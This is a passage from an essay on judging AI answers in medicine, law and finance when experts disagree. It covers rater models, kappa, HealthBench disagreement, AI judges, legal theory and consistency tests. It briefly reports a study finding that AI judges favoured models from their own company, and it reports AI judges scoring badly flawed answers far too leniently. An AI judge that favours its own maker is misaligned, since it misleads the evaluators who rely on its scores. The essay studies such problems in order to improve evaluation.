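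The Dawid-Skene model, which estimates each rater's error rates, can help a lot when experts differ in skill. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) describes a simulation with 12 raters, of whom five were good, five were mediocre and two were no better than chance. The model recovered the true labels six to seven percentage points more often than majority vote did. Without the two worst raters, the advantage fell to between 3.0 and 3.5 points. It grew to about 9 to 11 points when raters missed true cases more often than they raised false alarms, because the model estimates those two kinds of error separately.

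The model assumes that, once the true answer is fixed, experts make errors independently of one another. But real experts who trained together may make the same mistakes. Suppose two doctors from the same school always give the same answer and are right 70% of the time, while a third works independently and is right 90% of the time. With enough cases, the model will treat the first two doctors' agreement as evidence of accuracy. It will estimate that they are always right and that the third, who agrees with them 66% of the time, is right only 66% of the time.

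Experts can also share errors because some cases are hard for everyone. *When AI and Experts Agree on Error* (2026) found that dermatologists were much less accurate on skin images that AI models had misclassified. Some later statistical models therefore estimate each case's difficulty as well as each rater's skill. *Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models* (2026) summarises these models.

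With only two raters, the ratings alone can't show which is more reliable. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends the Dawid-Skene model for three or more raters. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) applied the model to two AI classifiers, but used 400 human labels to set the starting values.

### Agreement beyond chance

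Two doctors who approve nearly every answer will agree most of the time even if neither reads the answers. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often the two would agree if each kept the same overall approval rate but handed out approvals at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. (Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to more than two raters.)

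In this invented example, the same two doctors grade two sets of 100 answers. Each doctor is right 90% of the time in both sets, and their errors are independent.

| | 50 good answers, 50 bad | 95 good answers, 5 bad |
|---|---|---|
| Both approve | 41 | 77 |
| Only the first approves | 9 | 9 |
| Only the second approves | 9 | 9 |
| Both reject | 41 | 5 |
| Observed agreement | 82% | 82% |
| Chance agreement | 50% | 76% |
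| Kappa | 0.64 | 0.25 |

In the second set, each doctor approves 86 answers, so they would agree by chance 76% of the time (0.86² + 0.14²). Kappa is therefore (0.82 − 0.76) / (1 − 0.76), or 0.25. The doctors are just as accurate as before, but a reader who saw only the kappas would think they had become much worse. Comparing kappas across benchmarks is therefore risky unless the benchmarks have a similar mix of good and bad answers.

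### The same agreement, different accuracy

HealthBench, OpenAI's benchmark of health conversations, uses GPT-4.1 to grade answers against criteria that doctors have agreed on. To check the grader, its developers collected 60,896 yes-or-no judgements from doctors and concluded that GPT-4.1 agreed with them about as well as they agreed with one another. Kaul and Khurshid accept the finding but show how little it reveals about accuracy. They take the 5,105 cases in which GPT-4.1 and two clinicians judged whether an answer was free of factual errors:

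| | Both clinicians say yes | Clinicians split | Both clinicians say no |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 says yes | 3,175 | 1,050 | 246 |
| GPT-4.1 says no | 221 | 208 | 205 |

GPT-4.1 agrees with the two clinicians about as much as they agree with each other. The clinicians agree on 75% of the cases (kappa 0.26), and GPT-4.1 agrees with 79% of their individual labels (kappa 0.24).

Nobody knows the true answers, so Kaul and Khurshid consider two possibilities. In the first, GPT-4.1 is right whenever all three agree and wrong in every other case. It is then right in 3,175 + 205 = 3,380 of the 5,105 cases, or 66.2%. The clinicians supplied two labels per case, or 10,210 in total, and their correct labels are:

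- 6,760 from the cases in which all three agree;
- 1,258 from the cases in which they split, since one of the two must be right;
- 934 from the 467 cases in which both clinicians disagree with GPT-4.1.

That makes 8,952 correct labels, or 87.7%. (Kaul and Khurshid give 87.6%, presumably by rounding down.)

In the second possibility, GPT-4.1 is always right, so the clinicians' correct labels are the ones that match it. There are 6,760 of these in the unanimous cases and 1,258 in the split ones, for a total of 8,018, or 78.5%. The same recorded judgements are therefore consistent with the clinicians being 21 points more accurate than the model or 21 points less accurate.

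If the unanimous verdicts are right, GPT-4.1's accuracy is 66.2% plus whatever it gets right among the other 1,725 cases, which make up 33.8% of the total. It is unlikely to get all or none of those right. An evaluator could estimate its accuracy on them by checking a random sample against better evidence, such as published trials. More opinions like those already collected would help less, and they would not reveal errors in the unanimous cases.

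A panel may also be less independent of the written guidelines than it seems. Kaul and Khurshid examined the 1,135 criteria in HealthBench Professional, a later benchmark that also relies on clinicians' judgement. About 86% of the criteria on clinical facts or decisions came directly from a passage in a guideline or similar document. When a panel and a guideline agree, an evaluator who treats them as separate evidence may be counting the guideline twice.

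### Why doctors split

Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed all 60,896 judgements, which came from 186 doctors and covered 29,511 cases. Each case pairs one answer with one of 34 criteria, and the doctors marked the criterion as met or not met. They split on 22.5% of the cases. The variance in the ratings had three parts:

| Source | Share of variance |
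|---|---|
| The doctor (some are stricter than others) | 2.4% |
| The criterion (some are harder to meet) | 15.8% |
| Unexplained | 81.8% |

Borgohain and Mariathas treat the unexplained part as noise in the doctors' judgements, which probably overstates the noise, because some of that part must reflect differences in how good the answers are. The variance among doctors who grade the same case is half the chance that two of them disagree, or about 0.11, and the total variance is 0.18. By this rough calculation, disagreement about the same case accounts for about 60% of the total, and real differences between answers account for much of the rest.

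Replacing the strictest or most lenient doctors would hardly reduce disagreement. When Borgohain and Mariathas removed the votes of seven doctors with unusual grading patterns, the disagreement rate changed by only 0.06 percentage points. Rewriting the criteria might not reduce it much either, since the choice of criterion explained at most 7% of the variation in whether doctors disagreed.

Missing information had a clearer effect. For 8,526 cases, a separate group of doctors had already classified the uncertainty in the conversation:

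| Type of uncertainty | Cases | Doctors split |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% |
| Genuine medical ambiguity only | 2,376 | 13.4% |
| Missing context or unclear wording | 3,420 | 28.0% |

The odds of a split were 28 to 72 when information was missing and about 13 to 87 when there was no uncertainty, for an odds ratio of 2.55. For genuine medical ambiguity, the odds ratio was 1.01, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.82 to 1.25.

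The doctors in HealthBench judged whether an answer met a criterion, so their agreement does not show that they agree about treatment when the medicine is ambiguous. Two doctors who would treat a patient differently can still agree that a good answer should mention the uncertainty. Of HealthBench's seven themes, doctors disagreed least on criteria about expressing uncertainty (19%) and most on criteria about asking for more context (30%).

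The easiest way to improve a test case is to supply the facts an expert would ask for, such as the patient's age, other illnesses, current medicines and country. Before anyone grades an answer, a few experts could read each draft case and list what else they need to know. If a case is meant to test whether a model detects missing information, the writer should leave that information out and describe a good response in the criterion.

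Better writing will not remove most disagreement. If it brought the 28.0% down to 13.2%, the overall rate in these cases would fall from 19% to 13%. That assumes the missing information caused the extra disagreement, and the type of uncertainty explained only about 3% of the variation in whether doctors disagreed. Some of the remaining disagreement may arise because individual doctors are inconsistent. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists who read the same breast biopsy twice gave the same answer only 53% of the time for one borderline diagnosis. Nobody in HealthBench graded the same case twice, so its data can't be used to measure this inconsistency. Future panels could easily include a few repeated cases.

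### Two oncologists and several AI judges

Missing information also divided the experts in Ashrafi, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *OpenMTB-Audit*. The benchmark contains 500 invented lung cancer cases, each with a proposed treatment that a model has to label as supported, partially supported, unsupported or impossible to judge because of insufficient information. Two oncologists independently labelled 50 of the cases. One matched all 50 reference labels. The other matched 34, for a kappa of 0.55:

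| Reference label | Second oncologist agreed |
|---|---|
| Unsupported | 19 of 20 |
| Partially supported | 8 of 10 |
| Supported | 6 of 10 |
| Insufficient information | 1 of 10 |

The two oncologists agreed almost completely about treatments that lacked support. In seven of their 16 disagreements, the first followed the benchmark's rule that certain facts, such as earlier treatment, must be present, while the second thought the tumour's genetics were enough. In three others, they differed over whether an approved drug counts as supported when a better one may exist.

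The perfect score shows that an expert can apply the benchmark's definitions consistently. It doesn't show that the definitions are right. A model that reasoned like the second oncologist would score 68%. The researchers deliberately included many hard cases, 30 of them chosen because AI systems disagreed, so the two oncologists would probably agree more often on ordinary patients. Ashrafi and colleagues kept the disagreements in their data instead of forcing a consensus.

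Experts are slow and expensive, so many evaluators now use an AI judge instead. Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI*, gave three leading models the same medical answers and the same rubrics. Their average scores on two of the tasks were:

| | Physicians | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landmark diagnostic cases | 74% | 57% | 74% | 59% |
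| Published hospital case conferences | 88% | 71% | 77% | 80% |

On the first task, the judges' averages differed by up to 17 points. An evaluator can't fix this by adding a constant to each judge's scores, because strictness varied with the task. Claude was the harshest of the three judges on the case conferences but the most lenient on a set of emergency cases, where its scores averaged 82% and the physicians' averaged 78%.

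Buckley and colleagues then trained a smaller model on between 2 and 46 physician-scored cases per task. On three of five tasks, its agreement with physicians matched or exceeded their agreement with each other. Buckley and colleagues suggest that researchers could retrain such a judge on a different panel's scores to see whether a study's conclusions change. That would be a useful test of how much the conclusions depend on the choice of panel, but a judge trained to imitate a panel will also learn the panel's mistakes.

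In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, Afrasyab (2026) deleted half of the user's last message in medical conversations and tested whether models responded with suitable caution. Four AI judges each approved between 66% and 84% of a sample of 50 responses. One independent clinician approved 52% and another 70%, so whether an AI judge was too lenient depends partly on which clinician is the standard. Some of the disagreement may come from the test itself, because the question was still answerable after the deletion in 14 of the 33 different prompts behind the sample.

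Afrasyab also found that judges tended to favour models from their own company, enough to change which model looked safest. Buckley and colleagues found no such systematic preference. Until researchers can explain the difference, it seems sensible to use judges from several companies and check their judgments against people's.

### Which experts to believe

All these methods depend on the evaluator having picked the right experts. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how a novice can reasonably choose between two experts who contradict each other. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* explains that the novice can try to judge either the issue itself or the experts' reliability. Judging the issue is unpromising because the experts know so much more about it. Goldman examines five kinds of evidence that a novice could use to judge reliability.

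A novice who does not understand the evidence can still notice that one expert answers every objection while the other leaves several unanswered. This is weak evidence of expertise, since a skilled debater can look better informed than they are. Credentials are also evidence, but they only reflect the judgement of other experts.

Evidence of experts' interests is often easier to find. Goldman cites a study of research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of nonprofit-funded reports reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. A bias that a whole field shares is harder for an outsider to detect.

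The number of experts on each side is less informative than it seems. Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. Each follower is exactly as reliable as the guru, but hearing from them adds nothing. Bayes' rule shows why. For a claim H that expert X believes, the novice should multiply the odds of H by

P(X believes H, if H is true) / P(X believes H, if H is false).

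If Y believes it too, the novice should multiply again by

P(Y believes H, if X does and H is true) / P(Y believes H, if X does and H is false).

Suppose a novice gives claim H even odds, and experts X and Y are each right 80% of the time. If X endorses H, the odds are multiplied by 0.8 / 0.2 = 4, which makes H 80% likely. If Y independently agrees, the odds become 16 to 1, or 94%. If Y follows X blindly, Y would agree whether X was right or wrong, so H stays at 80%. Y's agreement also adds nothing if Y copies X only 40% of the time, as long as Y is no more likely to do so when X is right. Two independent experts can therefore provide stronger evidence than one expert with a hundred blind followers.

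The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that a novice should assume experts' opinions are independent unless there is evidence to the contrary. Goldman disagrees, because people in the same field often learn from the same few sources. Goldman's view seems right for panels of doctors who trained on the same guidelines, and even more so for AI judges that learned from much of the same text.

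Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence of which expert to trust. A novice can't check an astronomer's calculations, but can see whether the predicted eclipse happens. A patient can often tell whether a treatment worked. Advice about the next thirty years of investment returns is harder to check, and a juror usually has no way to look up an expert witness's record. Goldman concludes that novices have some legitimate ways to choose, but their position is often daunting.

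Sometimes this evidence does not favour either expert. Philosophers disagree about what to believe when two equally informed and reliable people reach opposite conclusions. Some say both opinions deserve equal weight, because nothing outside the disputed question favours either. Others say that one person may have reasoned better on this occasion, whatever their general record, and that this should count. An evaluator who can't tell which of them reasoned better ends up giving them roughly equal weight. In the example above, one expert multiplies the odds by 4 and the other divides them by 4, so the odds are unchanged and the evaluator has no basis for marking either answer wrong.

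Giving experts equal weight does not always mean averaging their recommendations. If one adviser recommends 80% in shares for a client who can tolerate losses, and another recommends 40% for a client who can't, a portfolio with 60% in shares may suit neither.

### One answer or the whole spread

Most benchmarks reduce a panel's opinions to a single correct answer. Elangovan and colleagues show that if 60% of experts choose the majority answer, another expert with similar training will match it about 60% of the time, and has almost no chance of scoring 80% or more on 100 such questions. Guessing at random between two options would score about 50%, so a test made up of these questions can barely distinguish an expert from someone who is guessing.

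Elangovan and colleagues tested how disagreement among experts affects scores, using 500 chest X-rays that five radiologists had labelled. Three other radiologists matched the majority label about 95% of the time when all five had agreed, but only 63% of the time when the panel had split three to two. The comparison with AI also changed. One task was to spot medical devices such as tubes, scored by F1, which penalises both missed devices and false alarms. Where the panel was unanimous, the radiologists scored 0.98 and led GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 by more than 0.22. Where the panel was most divided, the radiologists' score fell to 0.72, while the AI models stayed near 0.76 and appeared better. The researchers recommend reporting scores separately for each level of agreement.

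An evaluator can also keep every expert's answer and score the model against the whole distribution. *A deep learning system for differential diagnosis of skin diseases* (2019) came closer to this by combining ranked lists of up to three diagnoses from three dermatologists. The combined lists were more reproducible than those of individual dermatologists (0.73 against 0.62). *Conformal prediction under ambiguous ground truth* (2023) turns such lists into a probability for each diagnosis, called a plausibility.

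*Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) scores predictions against distributions of this kind, using simulated dermatologists. One of its measures is the Brier score, the squared gap between a stated probability and what turns out to be the answer. Suppose three of five surgeons would operate and two would wait. An assistant states a probability that surgery is the better choice, and lower penalties are better:

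| Assistant's probability for surgery | Penalty if the key says "surgery" | Average penalty against the five surgeons |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.00 | 0.40 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.33 |
| 60% | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| 0% | 1.00 | 0.60 |

An assistant scores best under the single-answer key by expressing complete certainty, and under the full distribution by reporting the actual balance of opinion. If the assistant gives only a recommendation, the evaluator could award 0.6 for surgery and 0.4 for waiting. Borgohain and Mariathas add that keeping all the answers lets an evaluator distinguish a model that is wrong by everyone's standard from one that sided with the minority.

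*How to Evaluate Medical AI* (2025) compares a model's agreement with several experts to the experts' agreement with one another. In its data, a model's score could change severalfold depending on which expert served as the reference. Comparing agreement in this way shows whether a model falls within the normal range of expert opinion, but the main weakness of agreement as a standard remains, because if most of the panel is wrong, a model scores best by being wrong in the same proportion.

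Small panels give a poor picture of how expert opinion divides. If three of five surgeons prefer to operate, that is compatible with anywhere from about 15% to 95% of all surgeons preferring to operate. In HealthBench, 94% of the cases had only two graders, so a split in one of those cases is almost no evidence of how the profession divides.

A vote count also leaves out the experts' reasons. Suppose two of five surgeons would wait rather than operate. If those two think the operation is less likely to succeed than the others do, a good answer should express uncertainty about the facts. If all five agree on the chances but differ over how much risk is worth taking, a good answer should explain the choice and ask what the patient prefers. An evaluator can tell these cases apart only by asking the experts to explain their votes.

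## Judging legal answers when opposing conclusions can both be sound

Not all legal questions have a clear answer. In *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers*, Salinas, Frieders and colleagues (2026) selected 40 questions of the kind first-year students ask about contract law. The professors who wrote the questions labelled 24 as having a clear answer, seven as depending on a vague standard, and three as lacking a clear rule or precedent.

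Suppose someone promises $10,000 to the winner of a swimming race, then withdraws the offer when the swimmers are halfway. Contract law has a clear answer to whether the winner can claim the prize, but not to whether an aunt must keep a promise to pay her nephew every month if he quits his part-time job to study. A promise usually binds only if the other side gives something in exchange, which lawyers call consideration. One lawyer could argue that the nephew gives up his job in exchange for the money. Another could argue that the aunt is offering a gift, and that quitting is only a condition for receiving it.

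Lawyers also disagree about how to read a text. *Generative Gap Filling* (Arbel and Hoffman, 2026) cites a case in which a Swiss buyer and a New York seller disputed whether "chicken" meant only broilers or included stewing fowl. A lawyer who starts from the word's ordinary meaning may reach a different answer from one who starts from trade custom. More facts about the product would not settle which method is right.

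### Do hard cases have right answers?

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart thought that judges have discretion when it is unclear whether a rule applies. In a passage quoted by Oxford Law Blogs (2024), he denied that such cases have "one uniquely correct answer", as opposed to a reasonable compromise between conflicting interests. This discretion has limits. According to *Hart on Judicial Discretion*, he distinguished a court's work from a game in which the score is whatever the scorer decides.

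Ronald Dworkin replied that the law still binds judges in hard cases. *The "Hart-Dworkin" Debate* (Shapiro, 2007) explains his argument with *Henningsen v. Bloomfield Motors*, in which a person who had signed away the right to sue was injured by a defective car. The court found no explicit rule that let it ignore the waiver, but it held the manufacturer liable based on principles, including the special obligations of carmakers. For Dworkin, a valid rule decides every case it covers, while judges have to weigh a principle against other principles. Dworkin also imagined an ideal judge who finds the theory that shows the existing law in its best moral light, and he held that the right answer is whatever that theory implies (Dyzenhaus, 2022, *Dworkin and Unjust Law*).

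If Dworkin is right, one of the two lawyers is mistaken about the aunt's promise, and an answer key could in principle give the correct conclusion. But to find out which lawyer is mistaken, an evaluator would have to do the ideal judge's work, and another evaluator could defend a different theory of the same law. If Hart is right, there may be no correct conclusion until a court supplies one. An answer key that lists only "yes" would then be wrong, even if excellent experts wrote it.

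Hart's and Dworkin's views both give an evaluator reason not to fail an answer for its conclusion alone. They differ more over how an answer should describe the uncertainty. A rubric that gives a point for saying that the law does not settle the question assumes Hart's view. Giving the point for saying that lawyers disagree would be more neutral, because Dworkin could accept that too.

Clients often want a prediction of what a court will do, which an evaluator can check once the court has ruled. But outcomes are a poor measure of other legal work. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *JudgmentBench*, point out that a strong brief can lose because of bad facts or a judge's preferences, and a weak one can win because the law clearly favours its side.

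### What law professors prefer

Another approach is to ask experts which of two answers is better, without first deciding what a correct answer would be. Salinas and colleagues recruited 16 professors from 14 American law schools, all of whom taught contracts from the same textbook. The professors wrote short answers to questions their colleagues had submitted. Salinas and colleagues told them to spend no more than three minutes writing each answer and to avoid research, as if students were waiting after class. Gemini 2.5 Pro and NotebookLM, a Google tool with access to the textbook, answered the same questions at a similar length.

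The professors then made 2,918 comparisons without knowing who or what had written each answer. Each time, they chose the answer they would rather give a student, with no ties allowed. They preferred the AI answer to a colleague's about 75% of the time. They could also flag an answer as poor enough to harm a student's learning. On average, 3.53% of the professors who read an AI answer flagged it, compared with 12.06% for a colleague's answer. The rates for individual professors' answers ranged from 1% to almost 40%.

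The AI models did about as well on the seven questions with vague standards as on questions with clear answers, but seven is so few that the study could easily have missed a difference. Longer answers tended to win, but Salinas and colleagues found that length and other features of style did not fully explain the models' success, so the content probably mattered too. The professors could have written better answers with more time and a chance to look things up.

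For contested questions, a more basic limitation is that a preference does not show whether someone favored an answer for its reasoning or its conclusion. A professor who thinks the aunt's promise is binding may choose an answer because it reaches the same conclusion or because it is better argued, and the vote is the same in either case.

### Does agreement show a shared standard?

Salinas and colleagues tested whether the professors shared a professional standard or little more than a preference for AI answers. They measured how often two professors who judged the same pair of answers made the same choice, then compared this rate with a minimum calculated from the votes. If a proportion p of the judges preferred the AI answer, the minimum is |1 − 2p|. Observed agreement tended to be substantially higher, which they interpret as evidence of a shared professional standard.

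This test is weaker than it looks, because both numbers come from the same vote count. If K judges compare a pair of answers and m of them are in the minority, the observed agreement is

1 − 2m(K − m) / (K(K − 1))

and the minimum is 1 − 2m/K. The difference between them is

2m(m − 1) / (K(K − 1)),

which can never be negative. It equals twice the share of judge pairs in which both judges sided with the minority. With ten judges, the results are:

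| Votes | Observed agreement | Minimum | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 to 0 | 100% | 100% | 0 points |
| 9 to 1 | 80% | 80% | 0 points |
| 8 to 2 | 64% | 60% | 4 points |
| 7 to 3 | 53% | 40% | 13 points |
| 5 to 5 | 44% | 0% | 44 points |

Agreement exceeds the minimum by most when the judges split evenly, which is hardly a sign that they share a standard.

Chance agreement, which Cohen's kappa also uses, is a better baseline than the calculated minimum. If each professor chose the AI answer 75% of the time regardless of content, two professors would agree 62.5% of the time by chance. That minimum is only 50% for a large panel, so judged against it, these professors would appear to share a standard when they shared only a preference for AI answers.

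The observed rates averaged about 65% for hypothetical cases and for questions about legal doctrine, 68% for questions about particular cases or statutes, and 77% for policy questions. The rates for hypothetical cases and doctrine are barely above 62.5%, and hypothetical cases, which apply the law to new facts, are the closest of the four types to legal advice. The professors probably did share some criteria on policy questions, although a shared preference for longer answers would also raise the rate.

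Salinas and colleagues also have better evidence for a common standard. Professors were more likely to choose a colleague's answer over an AI answer when other professors had favoured that colleague's answer too. This suggests they recognised some of the same strengths, although, as with any expert panel, they could also have shared mistakes.

### Rubrics and pairwise preferences

Evaluators can ask experts to score each answer against a rubric or to choose the better of two answers. Yang and colleagues compared these methods on 30 tasks from commercial legal practice, such as rewriting a clause to favour a client. For each task, they told Claude Opus 4.6 to write excellent, good and intermediate answers, with these levels applied to six dimensions, including precision, completeness and nuance. A panel of 51 lawyers then gave 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 pairwise preferences.

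| | Rubric scores | Pairwise preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Individual judgements that matched the intended order | 54% | 67% |
| Rank correlation with the intended order, after pooling | 0.15 | 0.91 |
| Median time per judgement | 4.7 minutes | 1.9 minutes |

Guessing would score 50% on the first row and about zero on the second. The pooled result for preferences is nearly perfect even though individual lawyers were wrong a third of the time. Each task had about 17 preferences for each pair of quality levels. If 17 lawyers judge independently and each is right 67% of the time, their majority is right about 93% of the time. An evaluator who has only one lawyer per comparison should expect much less reliable results than the 0.91 suggests.

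Length explains part of the advantage. The better answers were usually longer, so the researchers generated new versions of the weaker answers to reverse the difference in length, and collected 300 more comparisons. They estimate that about 66% of the preferences' advantage over chance was associated with length. Without that part, individual preferences would match the intended order about 56% of the time, close to the 54% for rubrics. But this adjustment may be too harsh, because dealing with more exceptions and details can make a legal answer longer.

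Nagl (2026) raises further objections in *SoK*, an October review of research on grading legal answers. The instructions to Claude changed all the dimensions of quality together, whereas real answers differ in which issues they address, and rubrics are good at detecting those differences. Nobody had validated the rubrics against graded answers, and they may have been a poor match for the differences that Yang and colleagues created. In about three-quarters of the comparisons on individual criteria, the better and worse answers received the same number of points.

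Nagl's main objection to pairwise comparison is that a bare preference gives no reasons and only a relative result, so the better of two answers may still be bad. A student who loses a comparison does not learn what was missing and has nothing specific to contest. Nagl therefore considers the method more suitable for ranking AI models than for grading exams. Evaluators can also combine comparison with a rubric. In a study of American law exams that Nagl cites, an AI judge that did this performed about as well as one that scored each answer against the rubric.

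Pooling preferences into one ranking also hides disagreements between lawyers. In *LegalBench2*, Guha describes a benchmark in which several attorneys rank answers to the same tasks, which would let researchers build a separate leaderboard for each attorney. If one attorney values caution and another values brevity, each could choose a model that suits them. This would work less well where an attorney's preference is based on a mistake about the law, because models that make the same mistake would rank higher.

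### Giving credit for the argument

Some answer keys already accept more than one answer. *Validate Your Authority* (Demir and Canbaz, 2026) tested whether models could identify how a court had treated an earlier decision, for example by criticising it or by distinguishing it from the new case. For 46 of the 239 citations, the key accepted more than one label, which is fairer than insisting on one. But the researchers excluded citations on which reasonable experts might disagree, so the best model's 79% accuracy on broad categories does not apply to contested citations.

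Under German examination law, Nagl explains, an examiner may not mark a solution wrong if it is defensible and the candidate argues for it consistently and with weighty reasons. The examiner can still give a weak argument for a defensible result fewer points than a strong one. If a candidate challenges the grade, a court can check whether the examiner marked a defensible answer wrong.

A rubric can follow this rule by giving points for reasons instead of results. An invented rubric for the aunt's promise might give one point for each of the following:

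- stating that the promise needs consideration to be binding;
- explaining how quitting the job could count as something given in exchange;
- explaining how it could instead be a condition of a gift;
- reaching a conclusion that follows from the argument.

A "yes" and a "no" could both earn four points if well reasoned, while a "yes" with no reasoning would earn none, even if a court later agreed with it.

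Longer questions are harder to mark because an early conclusion can determine which issues come up later. To adapt an example of Nagl's, suppose a question gives four points for deciding whether a contract exists and six for calculating damages. A candidate who defensibly argues that there is no contract has no reason to calculate damages. This answer can earn at most 40% if the examiner marks it out of ten, but it can earn full marks for less work if the examiner marks it out of four. Nagl leaves it to the examiner to set a rule that makes such answers comparable.

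It is unclear whether AI judges can apply this kind of rubric fairly, because Nagl found no study that had tested one on alternative solutions. In a related Thai study of bar exam essays, the grading regulations did not cover one point, and three examiners disagreed. Of 26 AI judges, 22 gave scores in or near the majority's range, and none reproduced the defensible minority view. AI judges can also be too generous. In a Polish study, an AI judge given the official criteria and the correct legal analysis scored three AI-written judgments between 85 and 90 out of 100. The examination committee had failed all three for fundamental errors, with scores between 8 and 37.

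### Contracts with a hidden answer

For some legal questions, an evaluator can obtain a known answer. When a contract is silent on a disputed point, courts usually say they are trying to give the parties the deal they would have intended. Arbel and Hoffman hide a clause that the parties did write and ask readers to predict it from the rest of the contract. This is their response to critics of using AI to fill gaps in contracts, who object that no experiment could show whether its answers are correct because legal meaning has no accessible ground truth.

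One contract was between a rapper and an agency that had arranged a concert. Readers learned that the rapper had cancelled after a fall, and chose among four answers about whether the agency could keep its commission. The hidden clause allowed this unless the agency's own gross negligence had caused the cancellation. Across three contracts, members of the public chose the correct answer 55% of the time, lawyers 59%, and six AI models 88%, compared with 25% expected from guessing. The models scored 87% on another 119 recent contracts.

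Much of this success comes from knowing what contracts usually say. When the models saw only the contract's title and the dispute, they still scored 68% on the first three contracts. In the larger set, they were right 94% of the time when the hidden clause followed the usual market or legal default, and 60% of the time when it did not. (An AI model sorted the clauses, so the split is approximate.) These figures imply that about 97 of the 119 clauses followed the default, so always choosing the default without reading the contract would score about 82%, not far below the models' actual 87%.

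The unusual clauses are a better test of whether a model reads the contract, because a model that only knew the defaults would get almost all of them wrong. The models got 60% of them right, which suggests that they also used the text of each contract. When the researchers rewrote contracts to favour the other side, the models' predictions shifted accordingly.

Even these answer keys require some interpretation. Another hidden clause let a bottle maker charge a customer for stock held because of the customer's forecast, if the stock became obsolete or stayed in storage for more than three months. The option marked correct was that the customer had to pay because of its forecast, and one marked wrong was that it had to pay because the bottles had been stored for so long. Arbel and Hoffman explain why they prefer the first, but the clause mentions both reasons, so a lawyer could fairly object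 to marking the second wrong.

### What carries over to contested questions

A hidden clause is easier to predict than some real gaps because the rest of the contract may contain traces of it. For instance, another section of the rapper's contract stated that a cancellation would not affect the agency's right to commission. A contract may contain fewer traces of a point that the parties never considered. Arbel and Hoffman also exclude questions that are openly about what the law ought to require, and gaps that the parties left because they disagreed, since in those cases there is no shared intention to recover.

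The results are a reason for evaluators to be careful about using lawyers' answers as an answer key. If a model is right 88% of the time and a lawyer is right 59% of the time, they can agree in at most 71% of cases. An evaluator who treated the lawyer as correct would mark at least 29% of the model's answers wrong, although only 12% were. The study had just 48 lawyers and judges and three contracts, so the true gap could be quite different. Before relying on any panel's reading of a contract, an evaluator could test the panel on a few questions whose answers are known but hidden from it. A good score would be weaker evidence that the panel can weigh competing principles, as the court did in *Henningsen*.

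Contested questions also have settled parts. An answer about the aunt's promise might cite a case that does not exist, misstate the meaning of consideration or apply the law of the wrong state. An evaluator can mark these errors without deciding whether the promise is binding.

For the part that remains open, it would help to record each expert's own conclusion before asking which answer they prefer. If professors who think the promise is binding choose a well-argued "no" about as often as their colleagues do, they are probably judging the argument. If they nearly always choose "yes", their votes mostly measure whether the model agrees with them.

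## Tests that work without an agreed correct answer

An evaluator can find some faults by comparing an assistant's answers with one another, without knowing which answer is best. For example, someone who can't say whether the aunt's promise is binding can still object if the assistant says "yes" in the morning and "no" in the afternoon.

Software engineers have used this idea, called metamorphic testing, since 1998. *From Untestable to Testable* (Terragni, 2026) explains that the tester changes an input in a known way and checks whether the output changes as it should. A program that squares numbers must give the same result for 7 and −7, and the tester can check this without knowing that the result is 49. A tester of financial advice might reword a client's question and check that the recommendation stays the same.

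Inconsistent answers can show that an assistant is wrong by at least a certain amount, even when nobody knows the right answer. Suppose it recommends 40% in shares and then 60% for the same client, and the right percentage is the same both times. The two errors add up to at least 20 points, so they average at least 10. Consistent answers don't limit how large the error could be, since an assistant that says 50% both times could be wrong by 5 points or by 50.

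*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) requires the chosen relation between inputs to logically imply a matching relation between their correct answers. It assumes that correct answers exist, even if nobody knows them. When experts disagree about the standard, the relation between answers has to hold under every standard they can defend, because an expert whose standard allows the two answers to differ can reject the test.

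Relations that look safe can also produce false alarms. Terragni's team ran about 560,000 tests on three older LLMs, with an average failure rate of 18%. They checked 937 of the failures by hand and found that only about 62% were real faults. In some of the others, the rewording had changed the meaning of the input, or both answers were acceptable.

### Asking the same question again

The simplest test is to repeat a question word for word. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, took 500 American federal appeals cases in which one judge had dissented. They had an LLM summarise the facts and the best arguments for each side, then asked three other models which side should win. Each model answered each question 20 times, on settings meant to minimise randomness. The researchers called a model unstable on a question if even one of its 20 answers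 named a different winner.

| Model (all from 2024) | Unstable questions | Answers that matched the court's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 | 10.6% | 52.9% |
| GPT-4o | 43.0% | 53.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 50.4% | 46.4% |

This definition of instability is strict. A model that independently favoured the same side 95% of the time on every question would still count as unstable on about 64% of them. Claude was far more stable than GPT-4o but matched the court's decisions no more often.

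A legal expert read pairs of opposing answers from the same model and found no unsound analysis in any of them. The answers differed only in the weight given to each argument. A lawyer who agrees with Hart that judges have discretion in hard cases could say that both answers were acceptable. But most lawyers also think courts should treat like cases alike. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme mention a Virginia judge who lost his job after tossing a coin to resolve a child custody case. Inconsistency matters less if a lawyer only wants help exploring the arguments. The test also forced the models to pick a winner, when a better answer might have been that the case was close.

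The format of the answer can affect how stable financial advice looks. *Generative AI as an Investment Advisor* (2026) had GPT 5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 each choose a portfolio with 30%, 60% or 90% in shares for 1,000 invented clients, five times per client. The models chose the same portfolio all five times for between 83% and 92% of clients. With only three options, a small change in a model's assessment changes its answer only if the client is near the boundary between two options.

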